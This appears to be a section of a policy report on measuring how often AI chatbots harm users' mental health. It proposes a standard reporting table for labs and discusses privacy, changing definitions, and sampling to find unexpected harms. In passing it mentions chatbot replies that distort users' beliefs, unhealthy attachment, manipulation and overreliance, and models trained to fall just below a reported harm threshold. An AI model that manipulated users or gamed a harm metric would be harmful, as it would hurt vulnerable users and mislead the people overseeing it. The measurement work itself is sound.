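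Even when researchers use identical questions, they must choose whether to divide the number of errors by the questions asked or by the questions answered. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and another answers 95 and gets 19 wrong. The error rates are 6% and 19% of questions asked, but 20% of questions answered for both models. The rate per question asked is more useful to someone worried about how many false statements reach the public, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer would prefer the rate per question answered.

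### A reporting table for AI labs

A reporting table would be easier to adopt than a common definition, because each lab could keep its own methods and would only have to describe them. The table below covers the choices that most affect a measured rate. The right-hand column shows the entries for the Claude study's rate of distorted beliefs.

| Item | What a lab should report | Sharma and colleagues |
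|---|---|---|
| Type of figure | Topic, signs of distress, bad replies, harm potential or caused harm | Harm potential |
| Product and dates | Product, model versions, period | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai, December 12–19, 2025; about 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Case definition | Full text, with exclusions | Four-level scale with published instructions; excludes users with malicious intent |
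| Rates by severity | One rate for each threshold | At least mild: 2.2%; at least moderate: 0.48%; severe: 0.076% |
| Attribution rule | How the lab decided on the cause | None for potential |
| Signs of actual effects | Rate, and what counted as a sign | 0.048%, from what users wrote in the same conversation |
| Observation window | Start, end and treatment of repeats | One conversation; repeats by the same user count again |
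| Ascertainment | Every step, with the models used | Screen by Claude Haiku 4.5, then ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Classifier errors | Sensitivity and specificity at each threshold | Within one level of a human's rating in 96% of comparisons; no figures for each threshold |
| Corrected rate | Rate after correction for errors, with its interval | Not published |
| Denominator | What it includes, and its size | 1.5 million conversations, including technical ones |
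| Rate per user | Share of users with at least one case | Not published |
| Rates by subject | Rate and traffic share for each subject | Published, for moderate and severe cases together; subjects overlap |
| Background rate | Rate in a comparison group | None |
| Changes in method | Old and new rates for the same data | Not applicable to a first study |

The Claude study does well on this table. Anthropic published its definitions, several thresholds and a breakdown by subject, which is much more than OpenAI has published about its 0.07%. The study lacks classifier errors, a corrected rate, a rate per user and a background rate. Anthropic would need more human labels to measure classifier errors and correct the rate, and a way to count accounts to calculate a rate per user. A background rate is harder to define for harm potential, since people who don't use a chatbot have no chatbot conversations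 to rate. Researchers could instead compare Claude's replies with what friends, search engines or other chatbots offer people with the same questions.

The row on severity would help most with comparisons between labs. If another lab published only its share of conversations that were "moderate or worse", readers could compare it with Anthropic's 0.48%, provided the labs' written definitions of the levels were similar. They could not make that comparison with a single rate for "concerning" conversations. Publishing rates at several thresholds also makes it harder for a company to choose the one that looks best, or to train a model whose replies fall just below the only reported level.

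Labs might neglect a voluntary table, as many researchers neglected the 2004 CONSORT checklist for harm. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that American states require companies to report high-risk events, such as escalating self-harm, in a standard form to the attorney general or another agency. A legal requirement would get more companies to report, but their numbers would be as hard to compare as the current ones unless regulators specified the definitions and denominators.

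### Privacy

Conversations about suicide and psychosis are among the most sensitive records a company holds, so privacy limits what researchers can measure and publish. Sharma and colleagues analysed only single transcripts because of privacy restrictions, and Danish law prevented the Danish team from sharing its data.

Most of the reporting table can be filled in with totals, which reveal little about anyone. OpenAI already publishes the share of users with warning signs, so a large lab can produce a rate per user without disclosing what people wrote. But the company has to link sensitive conversations to accounts for long enough to count them, and a list of users with possible psychosis could do harm if it leaked. A lab could reduce that risk by deleting the links once it had the totals.

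Letting outsiders check the labels is harder. An outside team can send its classifier instructions to a lab and get back only totals, but then it has to trust that the lab ran the classifier properly. A lab could also ask users for permission to have independent clinicians read a random sample of their conversations, and report how many refused. Neither arrangement gives outsiders the access that the Australian and American hospital researchers had to each other's data.

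### Changing definitions

Labs have good reasons to change their definitions, such as finding that the old one missed a common kind of delusion. Keeping the old definition just to make rates comparable over time would mean continuing to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones because its tools will evolve. The products change too. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* says general-purpose chatbots update so quickly that safety findings soon go out of date.

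The remedy is to use both definitions for a while. Suppose a lab's old definition gives a rate of 0.07% in October and its new one gives 0.10% for the same conversations. In January the lab uses only the new definition and gets 0.09%. Someone who compared the published figures would see a rise from 0.07% to 0.09%. In terms of the old definition, the January rate is about:

0.09% × (0.07 ÷ 0.10) = 0.063%

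So the rate has in fact fallen by a tenth, assuming the ratio between the definitions stayed the same. That becomes less likely as time passes and people use the product differently. The comparison is also possible only if the lab saved enough data from October to apply the new definition, or planned the change in advance.

Measured rates can also change when a lab keeps the same written definition but replaces the classifier that applies it. A newer classifier may recognize delusions that the old one missed, which would raise the measured rate even if users and replies stayed the same. A lab could detect this by keeping a few thousand conversations from users who had agreed to long-term storage and running each new classifier on them.

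### Harms that nobody thought to count

A shared standard could lead researchers to stop looking for harms outside it. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that current tests are poorly suited to unhealthy attachment, manipulation and overreliance, which develop through repeated interaction rather than in a single reply. Morrin's team adds lost sleep and withdrawal from other people to the list. If every lab had agreed in 2023 to report only dangerous instructions and hate speech, their figures might have been comparable but included none of these problems.

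Medical standards allow for unexpected harms. CTCAE has an "other, specify" entry in each section, and CONSORT Harms has an item on outcomes that researchers did not plan to measure. AI labs could keep a common set of measures and add an open category, then move a problem into the common set once it became frequent or serious enough.

Someone also has to look without a list of expected problems. If a new kind of harmful exchange occurs in one conversation in 1,000, reviewers who read *n* random conversations have the following chance of seeing at least one:

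1 − 0.999ⁿ

Reading about 3,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. A small team could read that many in a few weeks. Rarer problems need proportionally more reading, about 30,000 conversations for one that occurs once in 10,000. Even that much reading would miss harms that leave no trace in a transcript.
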